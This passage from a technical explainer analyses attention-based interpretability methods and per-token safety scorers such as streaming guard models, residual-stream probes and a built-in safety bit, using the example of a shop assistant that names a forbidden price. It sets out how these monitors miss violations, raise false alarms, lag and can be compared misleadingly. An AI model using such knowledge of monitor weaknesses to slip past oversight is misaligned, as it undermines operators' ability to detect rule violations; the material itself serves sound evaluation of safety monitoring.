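Adding up every layer's attention output $a$ and feed-forward output $m$ at the newest position $t$, together with the starting vector $x_t^0$, and multiplying by the column $U_w$ of the final matrix that belongs to token $w$, gives that token's logit:

$$\mathrm{logit}_w = x_t^0 U_w + \sum_{\ell} a_t^{\ell} U_w + \sum_{\ell} m_t^{\ell} U_w$$

The formula leaves out a rescaling step before the last matrix. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) build their method on this sum in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. Attention maps give direct information about only the middle term. The first term is the newest token's starting vector, which the residual stream carries to the final layer regardless of what the heads do. A map can therefore show no attention from "about" to itself even though "about" is still part of the calculation.

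The last term can be the largest. In the failures Rana studied, the final layer's feed-forward network raised the forbidden word's logit about fifteen times as much as that layer's attention lowered it.

The feed-forward term can't simply be divided among the earlier tokens, because the feed-forward network isn't linear. Suppose a unit outputs $\max(0, u + v - 1)$, where $u$ comes from "not" and $v$ from "price". It outputs 0.6 when $u = v = 0.8$, but 0 if either input is 0. Both tokens are necessary for the whole 0.6, so any split between them is a convention. The network's input also includes the output of the attention heads, so a large feed-forward contribution towards "90" could itself result from the word "price" in the rule.

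### When different weights give the same output

Brunner and colleagues also asked whether someone who knows a head's output could work out the weights that produced it. Stack the transformed value vectors of the $n$ tokens in view as the rows of a matrix $T$, and let $a$ be the head's row of weights, so that the output is $aT$. Another row $a + \tilde a$ gives exactly the same output, and is still a valid set of shares, if

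$$\tilde a\, T = 0, \qquad \sum_j \tilde a_j = 0, \qquad a_j + \tilde a_j \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } j$$

Each value vector has $d_v$ entries, so the rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$. The two equalities therefore impose at most $d_v + 1$ independent conditions on $n$ unknowns. When $n$ is larger than $d_v + 1$, the solutions form a space of at least $n - d_v - 1$ dimensions. Softmax weights are always positive, so moving them a small enough distance in any direction within this space also satisfies the inequality.

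Different attention weights can produce the same head output. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose transformed values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token's weight can be anything from 0 to 1, as long as the other two split the remainder equally. If the middle token were the constraint, its logged weight might be 0.01 or 0.99 for the same output.

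A head with 128 entries per value vector and a context of 4,096 tokens has at least 3,967 dimensions along which its attention weights can change without changing its output. This result doesn't always apply to short texts. Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, point out that it doesn't apply to their own models, which have 64 entries per head and inputs of about 19 tokens or fewer on average. There is also almost no room for alternative weights when one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0.

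The result doesn't affect the accuracy of a trace, because a logger reads or recomputes the actual weights rather than inferring them from the output. It does affect explanation. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) state that a faithful explanation should support the claim that different weights would have produced a different output. When many sets of weights give the same output, that claim can be false even for large changes to the weights.

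Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof ignores how a head produces its weights. A head computes its weights from the table of products $QK^{\top}$, and the rank of that table limits which weights are possible. The rank is at most $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. The researchers trained a small classifier with $d_k = 64$ on film reviews and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 alternative weight tables that met the three conditions above. Every alternative would have needed a product table of rank higher than 64, so the head could not have produced it.

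Random sampling can't rule out alternatives that the head could produce, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still regard attention weights as prone to being non-unique. But their objection is strong for a single position in a running model, where the keys are fixed and only the query can vary. A query of 128 entries has 128 free numbers, and keeping the output constant imposes up to 128 conditions, which usually leaves no continuous range of alternatives. This counting covers only exactly equal outputs, and a similar output is enough for the model to write "90" again.

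Other replies try to keep the part of the weights that matters. Brunner and colleagues define effective attention as

$$A^{\perp} = A - P(A)$$

where $P$ projects each row onto the directions that $T$ sends to zero. In the three-token example, every equivalent set of weights has the same effective attention: 0, 0.2 and 0.4. These numbers no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative.

Naim and Asher change the projection so that its results sum to 1. Individual results can still be negative, although they claim otherwise. With transformed values of −1, 0 and 1 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their projection gives about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. It also assigns a third of the attention to the middle token, whose value is zero.

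Effective attention maps of real models look different from raw attention maps. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, computed effective attention for BERT on five language tasks. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, they estimated that 27.9% of raw attention maps had vertical stripes, the usual sign of attention to special tokens, compared with 11.5% of effective attention maps. The separator became much less prominent, but the classification token at the start of the input remained prominent. Kobayashi and colleagues, who measured vector lengths, found that both tokens contributed little.

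The two repairs can disagree because effective attention discards weight that has no effect on the head's output but doesn't scale the remaining weights by the lengths of the value vectors. In the example of "Do" and "price", if the two value vectors point in different directions, effective attention leaves the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and still ranks "Do" first.

### Following tokens through the layers

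Contribution lengths and effective attention each describe one head in one layer. Other measures are meant to trace influence back to the words of the prompt.

| Measure | What it adds to the raw weight | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution length, $A_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$ | size of the value vector | direction, mixing, feed-forward layers |
| Effective attention | removal of weight that can't affect the head's output | size of the value vector, mixing, feed-forward layers |
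| Attention rollout | mixing across layers | value vectors, feed-forward layers, the token the model chose |
| Attention flow | mixing, with another rule for combining paths | the same as rollout |
| ALTI-Logit | direction, mixing and the chosen token | each earlier token's share of the feed-forward effect |

Rollout and flow come from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Both begin by averaging the heads of each layer. To allow for the residual stream, they then mix the average half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for every position keeping its own content. Rollout multiplies the results:

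$$R = \hat A^{L}\, \hat A^{L-1} \cdots \hat A^{1}, \qquad \hat A^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{\ell} + I\right)$$

Rollout multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to a top-layer position and adds up the results. Flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could pass through the network. Suppose the position of "about" gives a weight of 0.2 to "price" in $\hat A^2$, and "price" gives 0.25 to "not" in $\hat A^1$. Rollout assigns this path $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, whereas flow assigns it 0.2, the smaller capacity.

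Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out the input words one at a time to measure how much the prediction depended on each. The last layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the results, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement was much smaller in a pretrained model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema also assume the half-and-half mix for both measures, without estimating how much each position keeps.

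Both tests used models that read in both directions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a text-writing model the two measures favour the earliest tokens, and a two-token case shows how badly. The first token can only attend to itself. Let the second divide its attention equally between the two, so that its row in every $\hat A^{\ell}$ is 0.25 and 0.75. After 32 layers rollout leaves the second token with

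$$0.75^{32} \approx 0.0001$$

and gives everything else to the first. They propose correcting for the number of tokens that each position can see.

Rows of a rollout can also become too similar to be useful. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

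$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j \left| R_{ij} - R_{kj} \right|$$

When $\kappa$ is small, every row is close to the average row, so rollout gives nearly the same ranking of the input for every position. In the two-token case, $\kappa$ is exactly $0.75^{L}$. Biccari and colleagues also saw $\kappa$ shrink with depth in trained models, though those models estimated people's age from blood measurements rather than processing language. A per-token trace is meant to distinguish the step that produced "90" from the step that produced "about", so it needs rankings that differ between positions.

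*AtMan* (2023), which presents a rival method, makes the more basic criticism that rollout ignores the model's output probabilities. Rollout would give the same map for "90" as for any other word the model might have chosen at that step. On a question-answering test, rollout located the relevant passage with a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the rival method. Flow required too much computation to run on large models. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length makes it sixteen times as slow.

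ALTI-Logit, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, does take the chosen token into account. Let $c_{tj}^{\ell}$ be the sum, over the heads of layer $\ell$, of the contribution vectors from position $j$ to the newest position $t$. Multiplying it by $U_w$ gives the amount by which that position raised or lowered the logit of $w$. ALTI-Logit then divides this amount among the input tokens that position $j$ holds:

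$$\Delta_{w \leftarrow s} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{j \le t} \left(c_{tj}^{\ell}\, U_w\right) M_{js}^{\ell-1}$$

Here $M_{js}^{\ell-1}$ is the estimated share of input token $s$ in the vector at position $j$ on entering layer $\ell$. The method computes $M$ by multiplying matrices across layers, as rollout does, but its matrices contain estimates of how much each vector contributes to the next layer's vectors. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's. The word's score is $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$.

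The scores are signed, so opposing contributions offset each other. They also apply to the difference between two candidate words' logits. Ferrando and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the phrase "A report about the Impressionists", and the logit for "has" was 3.1 higher than the logit for "have". ALTI-Logit traced the difference mainly to "report", the word that makes "has" correct. For the shop, a negative score for the rule on "90" would favour the override reading, a positive one would favour priming, and a score near zero would suggest the attention had little effect.

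On several grammar datasets, ALTI-Logit ranked the grammatically decisive word higher than methods based on gradients or on deleting words did. A simpler version without $M$ did about as well, except when the decisive word was far from the prediction, which is also true of a rule at the top of a long prompt. But the tests rest on the assumption that a model relies on the word a grammarian would point to, so they are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. When the models scored the wrong form higher, the decisive word had usually contributed less, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

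ALTI-Logit leaves the feed-forward terms as a separate sum and doesn't assign them to input tokens. This is a weakness for the shop's question. If the heads carry "price" forward and a feed-forward layer responds by promoting "90", the rule has made the violation more likely, but the rule's score could still be negative. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so explaining why a query matched the rule's keys requires query-key attribution.

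Storing one signed score for each of 4,096 context tokens takes 8 KB per output token, or about 4 MB for a 500-token answer. Computing the scores requires the vectors at every position and layer, so most operators would have to replay the run to compute the scores.

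## Benchmark tests of per-token constraint scores

A constraint score is easier to test than attention data, because people can check whether the reply broke the rule. Most published tests use one broad constraint, that the text must not be harmful. The repair shop would need its own scorer for "Do not name a price", but that scorer would have the same problems with labels, delays and false alarms.

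### Three sources of a score

A separate model can compute the score by reading the text. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Alibaba's Qwen team presents in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), is a language model of 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters that receives each token as another model writes it. It has two classification heads on its last layer. (These are small classifiers and have nothing to do with attention heads.) One classifies the user's prompt, and the other classifies the reply after every token. If $h$ is the last layer's vector at the newest token, the reply head computes

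$$x = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(W_{\text{pre}}\,h), \qquad y = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{\text{risk}}\,x)$$

where $y$ holds the probabilities of "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". "Controversial" is for text that some policies allow and others forbid. An operator can count it as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). This kind of scorer works with any model whose text it receives, even a rented one, but its score carries no information about what happened inside that model.

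*PGuard* is a probe, so it uses vectors that the writing model has already computed. On the model Qwen3.5-9B it takes the residual stream at layers 20, 24 and 28. At each token a small gate gives every layer $l_i$ a weight $g_{t,i}$, and a classifier turns the weighted sum

$$x_t = \sum_i g_{t,i}\, h_t^{(l_i)}$$

into probabilities for 29 categories of risk. The simplest version has no memory and classifies each token's vector separately. Another keeps running averages of the form $m_t = \alpha h_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$, with several values of $\alpha$ so that some averages forget quickly and others slowly. The last carries its memory in a small recurrent network. None of them changes the text unless the operator's software acts on the score. (A probe can also take attention weights as its input, as the SAT Probe of Yuksekgonul and colleagues does.)

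In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) built the score into the model by inserting a module halfway up Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has one billion parameters. The module computes a number $z$ from the prompt and sets a "safety bit" $s$ to 1 if $z > 0$ and to 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means safe, which is the reverse of a constraint score. The upper layers receive the bit and adjust the reply to it. To train these layers, the researchers used each prompt twice, once with a helpful answer and $s = 1$, and once with a refusal and $s = 0$. Since the prompt was the same both times, only the bit determined which reply the model should write.

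### Getting labels for single tokens

People rarely agree on the exact token at which a text becomes harmful, and most datasets label only whole replies, so the Qwen team generates token labels automatically. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two checks on each prefix of an unsafe reply. In the first, several language models write continuations, known as rollouts, and Qwen3Guard-Gen, a sister model that reads complete text, classifies the completed replies. The prefix is suspect if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial. Because a model may write something harmful after an innocent opening, a much larger model also judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The first token at which the prefix fails both checks, and all later tokens, get the label of the whole reply. All earlier tokens count as safe.

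Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, leave out the check on the prefix alone. Their guard model, StreamGuard, learns to forecast harm. For a prompt $x$ and a prefix $y_{\le t}$, they sample $M$ continuations $\tilde y^{(m)}$, let a judge $\mathcal{O}$ score each completed reply between 0 and 1, and use the average as the label:

$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{O}\big(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, \tilde y^{(m)}\big)$$

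where $\Vert$ joins two pieces of text. They use 16 continuations, four from each of four models.

The two methods can give opposite labels to the same prefix. If 14 of 16 continuations of "The repair costs about" name a price, the forecasting label is $14/16 = 0.875$. The prefix would also pass the Qwen team's 85% check, but the larger model would label it "safe" because it contains no price. The 0.35 at "about" in the repair shop's trace fits neither label well, so the trace's header should state which kind of scorer produced the numbers.

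A forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only Llama 3 8B, the trained guard flagged 93.8% of unsafe test replies in time, compared with 85.9% when they used only Qwen2.5 7B. The shop can't learn from either figure how its own model would have continued. Both systems can also inherit mistakes from Qwen3Guard-Gen, since Kavumba and colleagues use it as their judge too.

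Labels for longer stretches of text avoid some of these difficulties. *PGuard* labels segments and trains its classifier only at positions near the end of each one. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the DMI-Lib team) scores whole sentences, on the grounds that single tokens are too fragmentary for stable decisions. Its dataset, StreamSafe, contains 62,000 full and partial conversations, with replies cut at punctuation marks. For unsafe replies, it includes more partial versions around the sentence where the unsafe content starts, so that the guard would learn to recognise that point.

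### Accuracy on whole replies

Most of the accuracy figures are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of violations that raise an alarm). On seven English benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged an F1 of 81.1 on replies, against 83.9 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, which reads the finished reply. Scoring during generation therefore lowered F1 by about three points. The 4-billion-parameter Stream model scored slightly higher than the larger one, at 81.8.

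The averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* use the higher of the strict-mode and loose-mode scores on each benchmark. An operator would need to know the correct labels already to choose modes this way. The choice makes little difference for replies, but for user prompts it raises the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 86.7 to 88.3.

*PGuard* reports that a probe did about as well as a separate guard model. On eight benchmarks of replies, the probe's versions had average F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.860, compared with 0.830 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 0.866 for Qwen3Guard-Gen. Adding memory raised the probe's score on Qwen3.5-9B from 0.795 to 0.833 with running averages and 0.860 with a recurrent network.

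The most direct comparison uses Qwen3-8B, since Qwen3Guard-Stream is based on the same model. The probe with running averages reached an F1 of 0.858, compared with 0.830 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. But it flagged 4.4% of the replies in WildChat, a collection of real conversations that the test treats as harmless, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 1.9%. For a shop whose customers mostly ask about washing machines, the extra flags could matter more than the 0.028 gain in F1.

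Scores from different papers are hard to compare. The Qwen team reports an F1 of 0.646 for its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on the SafeRLHF benchmark in strict mode. *PGuard* reports 0.930 for the same model and mode on a benchmark with the same name. The two teams presumably used different test examples or different rules for deciding which replies count as unsafe, so a ranking that combined their scores would mean very little.

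All these figures are based on one verdict per reply. A scorer can reach the right verdict by flagging the wrong token, so even a high F1 is weak evidence that it scored the token "90" correctly.

### Delay and cost

To measure detection delay, the Qwen team asked annotators to mark the earliest unsafe sentence in each of 813 unsafe replies. In nearly 86.0% of them, the first token Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged was inside the marked sentence. Detection was harder in replies that begin with the model's written reasoning. In a separate set of 569 such replies, about 66.8% of the detections came within the first 128 tokens.

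Kavumba and colleagues reused the 813 replies and counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard raised an alarm on time in 92.6% of replies, late in 2.5% and not at all in 4.9%. For Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode, the figures were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%.

This test is easier than it looks because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the replies, as Kavumba and colleagues mention in a footnote. A program that flagged every reply at its second token would always be on time and would hit the marked sentence about 91% of the time, more often than Qwen3Guard-Stream did. The results therefore need a check against harmless text. StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of harmless replies that resemble harmful ones, and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 4.6%. So StreamGuard leads mainly because it missed fewer harmful replies, not because it flagged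 everything. The test can't show whether forecasting gives useful advance warning.

The rates of on-time and false alarms also depend on how the forecasting labels combine the continuations' scores. When Kavumba and colleagues used the highest score as the label instead of the average, on-time alarms rose to 95.1% and false alarms to 6.8%. When they used the lowest score, on-time alarms fell to 82.5% and false alarms to 4.1%.

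Of the unsafe replies it detected, *PGuard* flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their length. This figure excludes the unsafe replies it missed. It may also be much higher because of replies that are harmful from the first sentence, like most of the Qwen team's 813.

Yu and colleagues counted a guard's early detections and the harmless replies it flagged at any point. These are their results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on four benchmarks from other teams.

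| Benchmark | Unsafe replies flagged within two sentences: SentGuard | Same: Qwen3Guard-Stream | Harmless replies flagged: SentGuard | Same: Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

SentGuard detects more unsafe replies early than Qwen3Guard-Stream does, with roughly the same level of false alarms. Most of its lead comes from WildGuardTest, where Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged only 67% of the unsafe replies after six sentences. The gap is wider on StreamSafe, where SentGuard flagged 89.8% within two sentences and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 36.9%. However, SentGuard's developers built StreamSafe and trained SentGuard on the same kind of data.

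The methods differ more clearly in overhead than in accuracy. *PGuard* reduced the number of tokens generated per second by at most 2.9% in its developers' tests, whereas running a second large guard model could raise the total serving cost to 2.7 times that of the model alone. But a probe has to be retrained for each new model, even within one model family. The text-reading guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed needed 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, or 24% to 97% of the time Llama 3 8B takes to generate a token. They can therefore keep up with the model, but they need their own hardware.

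SentGuard checks each sentence before showing it to the user, while the model writes the next one. Yu and colleagues simulated this with replies of about 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks that each took 36 milliseconds to check. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to a reply. Checking while the model wrote added 36 milliseconds at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. The user also sees the text one chunk late.

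### The false-alarm sum

A scorer that checks every token has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tokens, and errors at different tokens are independent. For a harmless reply of 500 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

so the scorer flags about 39% of such replies. To bring that down to 1%, it could afford only one error in about 50,000 tokens.

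Qwen3Guard-Stream reduces false alarms by flagging a reply only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. If errors are independent and affect 0.1% of tokens, the chance that both tokens in a given pair are misclassified is $0.001^2$, or one in a million. A 500-token reply contains 499 such pairs, so the scorer would flag about 0.05% of harmless replies of that length.

Neighbouring scores aren't independent, because they are computed from almost the same text. The prefix ending at "dollars" contains everything in the prefix ending at "90". If the scorer misclassifies a part number as a price, it may repeat the error one token later, because the part number is still in the prefix. The table keeps the error rate at 0.1% of tokens but varies the chance that an error at one token continues at the next.

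| Chance that an error continues | Harmless replies flagged: one alarm is enough | Harmless replies flagged: two in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 39% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 22% | 12% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 4.5% |

Correlation concentrates the errors in fewer replies, so the scorer flags far fewer than 39% of replies even without the two-alarm rule. Correlation also removes most of the rule's benefit. In the last row, waiting for a second alarm spares only one in ten of the replies that a single alarm would flag. An operator can't tell from the per-token error rate alone which row applies, so they should measure false alarms on whole harmless replies.

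The results in *PGuard* suggest that high scores can persist for many tokens. Among the test samples that the version with running averages flagged, over 95% had at least 20 consecutive tokens with scores above 0.5, and about 93% had at least 50. For the memoryless version, only 60% to 69% had a run of at least 50. These samples include correct alarms, which ought to last, so the figures don't measure how long errors last. But errors fade slowly from a running average, so a two-token rule would probably remove few of them.

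Checking less often has a similar weakness. *PGuard* tests accuracy by scoring every tenth token, which means 50 checks in a 500-token reply. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of error, the scorer would flag about 5% of harmless replies, but an error that lasts for 20 tokens would still show up at two checks.

Sentence-level scoring also requires fewer checks per reply. SentGuard flagged 7.4% of harmless replies, averaged over five benchmarks. If each reply had 16 independent checks, that would correspond to a false-positive rate of about 0.5% per check. A token-level scorer would need a rate of about 0.05% per token to flag the same share of harmless 160-token replies.

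A guard model that classifies finished text well can become much less accurate when it checks a reply repeatedly as it is written. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-Gen reached an F1 of 95.3 on complete StreamSafe replies, but when they ran it after each sentence, it flagged 45.4% of the harmless replies at some point. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, reached an F1 of 91.8 on complete replies and flagged 59.4% of the harmless ones when run after each sentence. Repeated checks create more chances for error, but this is probably only part of the reason, since both guards are designed to classify complete replies and may misclassify unfinished ones.

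Checking a flag with a different model is likely to help more than checking it with a second token from the same scorer, because two different models are less likely to make the same mistake. *PGuard* sent only the replies that its probe had flagged to a separate guard model. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, this cut the share of blocked replies from 0.215% to 0.056%. In a small test with jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model break its safety rules, precision on replies rose from 95% to 100%. Recall stayed at 86.4%, and the guard model can't raise it because it can't recover violations that the probe misses.

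### What 0.94 at "90" means

A score of 0.94 can be read as a 94% chance that the reply breaks the rule only if the scorer is calibrated, meaning that about 94% of the prefixes with that score do break the rule. F1, false-alarm rates and detection delays don't test calibration, because they depend only on whether a score is above or below the alarm threshold.

*PGuard* calls its thresholds calibrated in a different sense, meaning that its developers tuned a separate cutoff for each risk category on held-out data. In the version with running averages on Qwen3.5-9B, the cutoffs for text replies range from 0.18 for attacks on physical network equipment to 0.96 for drug crimes, so a score of 0.5 raises an alarm in the first category but not in the second. Differences in how common the categories are and how serious an error is may justify different cutoffs, but a score of 0.5 may not mean the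 same thing in both.

The meaning of an alarm also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a scorer flags 90% of replies that break the rule and 2% of those that don't. If half of the replies in a benchmark break the rule, about 98% of its alarms are correct. If only one of the shop's replies in 200 does, the share is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.005}{0.9 \times 0.005 + 0.02 \times 0.995} \approx 0.18$$

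so about four out of five alarms are false, even though the scorer hasn't changed. The shop should therefore check calibration on its own conversations. It could group prefixes by score and have people label a sample from each group. Five hundred prefixes from one reply share most of their text and shouldn't count as 500 separate tests.

The people who labelled the Aegis benchmark and OpenAI's moderation benchmark also used different standards for what counts as unsafe, so no single threshold fits both. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 85.7 on Aegis prompts in strict mode and 75.5 in loose mode, but on OpenAI's benchmark it scored 74.0 in strict mode and 80.3 in loose mode.

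Even a well-calibrated score of 0.94 applies to the whole prefix "The repair costs about 90". The Qwen team's labels reflect this, since every token after the first unsafe one is also labeled unsafe, even if it is harmless by itself. The 0.97 at "dollars" therefore doesn't indicate a second violation. If the assistant had added "but please call us to confirm", those words could also have scored high.

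The change in the score is a better guide to where the violation happened. The score rises most at "90", from 0.35 to 0.94. That identifies the token that most changed the scorer's estimate, but not the token or instruction that led the model to name a price. The model may already have been likely to name one when it produced "costs".

The two-alarm rule shifts the location again. With the shop's threshold of 0.90, the first pair of alarms is complete at "dollars", one token after the price. If the reply had ended at "90", the rule would have raised no alarm.

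### A score that changes the output

Changing a number in the output of Qwen3Guard-Stream or *PGuard* would not change the model's reply unless software acted on that number. In Safe Transformer, however, the reply depends on the bit. Feng and colleagues tested this on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest.

| Setting | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
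| Bit forced to 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit forced to 0 | 0.0% | 100% |
| Bit computed at the end of the prompt | 32.8% | 99.5% |

When Feng and colleagues forced the bit to 0, the model refused everything, so the bit influences the reply. Changing the bit and seeing the output change is stronger evidence of this than a high F1 could give. But with the bit forced to 1, the model still refused 39% of the unsafe prompts, much as the original model did, so those refusals must come from elsewhere in the model.

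When the model computes the bit itself, it refuses about two thirds of the safe prompts. The paper also reports an attack success rate of 0% to 0.7% in tests with adversarial prompts, which is to be expected from a model that refuses so readily.

A more basic limitation for a per-token trace is that the model sets the bit once, from the prompt, and keeps the same value for every token of the reply. In the repair shop's trace, the column would hold the same number from "The" to "dollars", so it couldn't show where the reply went wrong. The bit would help explain why the model answered at all, but not why the module classed the prompt as safe.

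Testing the bit as a predictor takes some care, because a bit that works prevents the violation it predicts. To find out whether a refused answer would have been harmful, a tester has to force the bit to 1 and read what the model writes.

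## Attention to a constraint and whether the output succeeds

An operator who has no scorer for a rule cannot rely on low attention to warn that the model will break it. In the repair shop's invented trace, a warning threshold of 0.10 would flag "The", "repair" and "costs" but not "90", where attention to the rule is 0.31. Published results also conflict. Wrong answers to factual questions had less attention on the constraint than correct ones, while wrong solutions to maths problems with added requirements had more attention on those requirements.

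### Less attention in wrong factual answers

The evidence for the alarm comes mainly from a 2023 study of the Llama-2 models by Yuksekgonul and colleagues. They asked the models for facts such as the year a basketball player was born, and began the answer with "The player was born in" so that the next token would probably belong to the year. The constraint span was the player's name. They recorded the attention weights from the pass that produced that next token.

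Their detector, SAT Probe, is a logistic regression on those weights. If $T$ is the last position before the answer and $C$ the constraint span, it computes

$$P(\text{constraint met}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{\ell,h} w_{\ell,h}\, \max_{c \in C} A^{\ell,h}_{Tc}\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $A^{\ell,h}_{Tc}$ is the weight that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ gives to token $c$, and training sets the numbers $w$ and $b$. The smallest model supplies 1,024 inputs, one per head, and the largest supplies 5,120. Taking the largest weight in the span helps with names like "Kelly Oubre Jr.", where "Oubre" received most of the attention and "Jr." very little. One minus the output could serve as a constraint score.

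Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ten datasets with over 40,000 prompts. The table gives AUROC for Llama-2-70B. "Confidence" is the probability the model assigned to its answer, and "both" is a regression on confidence and attention.

| Question | Prompts | Answers correct | Confidence | SAT Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 13,631 | 66% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
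| Football team's founding year | 8,825 | 38% | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 12,197 | 86% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 2,813 | 44% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Person's mother tongue | 919 | 46% | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Person's citizenship | 958 | 69% | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Organisation's headquarters | 756 | 66% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Book by a given author and period | 1,492 | 17% | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
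| Nobel laureate born in a given city | 1,290 | 21% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Word with given first and last letters | 1,352 | 36% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The bottom three datasets have two constraints per question, and SAT Probe multiplies the two probabilities. Averaged over all ten datasets, AUROC is 0.77 for confidence, 0.79 for SAT Probe and 0.82 for the two combined. The averages for the two smaller models are within 0.02 of these. Since a trace already stores the token's probability, the gain from 0.77 to 0.82 is the fairest measure of what attention adds, though it added nothing for birth years and songs.

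The 0.98 for mother tongues looks suspiciously high. The three models, in order of size, answered 48%, 46% and 46% of these questions correctly, while their accuracy on birth years rose from 18% to 66%. One possible reason is that many of the "errors" were acceptable answers in the wrong form. The test required an exact match with the expected text, a criterion that Yuksekgonul and colleagues call strict and a source of noise. A probe might easily recognise such cases without detecting any factual error.

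A high AUROC also doesn't establish that low attention predicts failure. Training can give some heads negative weights, so that more attention from those heads counts toward predicting a wrong answer. The evidence on whether more attention accompanies success comes from a separate analysis, in which the researchers sorted birth-year questions by the total length of the contribution vectors from the player's name. Accuracy rose with that total. On questions that only the larger of two models answered correctly, the larger model tended to have relatively more attention on the name.

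Fame could explain much of this. A regression on the attention weights predicted how well known a player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 on held-out players. Models also answer questions about famous players more accurately, and fame alone predicted whether a model's answer for a birth year was correct, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. Strong attention may therefore indicate a familiar name rather than cause the correct answer. Comparing right and wrong answers about equally famous players would help separate these explanations.

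SAT Probe makes its prediction before the model generates an answer, so its score depends only on the prompt. Two answers sampled from the same prompt would get the same score even if one was right and the other wrong. That is reasonable for a detector of hard questions, but a per-token trace is supposed to show where a particular answer went wrong.

On the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the probe performed about as well with attention from only the lower layers as with attention from all of them. An operator could therefore stop a pass early when failure looks likely, saving about half the computing time spent on failures in most datasets. On the 70-billion-parameter model, stopping early reduced accuracy somewhat.

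SAT Probe can also score each constraint separately, which a single confidence figure can't do. In the word questions on the largest model, it predicted failures on the first letter with an AUROC of 0.88 and on the last letter with 0.75. A shop with several rules would want this detail. But someone must first mark the constraint span, which is simple when a template inserts the player's name and much harder when a rule is spread over a long system prompt.

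The learned weights do not transfer perfectly, even between factual questions. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained one probe on all seven single-constraint datasets, its AUROC on the largest model fell from 0.79 to 0.69 for songs and from 0.81 to 0.76 for birth years.

### More attention in wrong solutions

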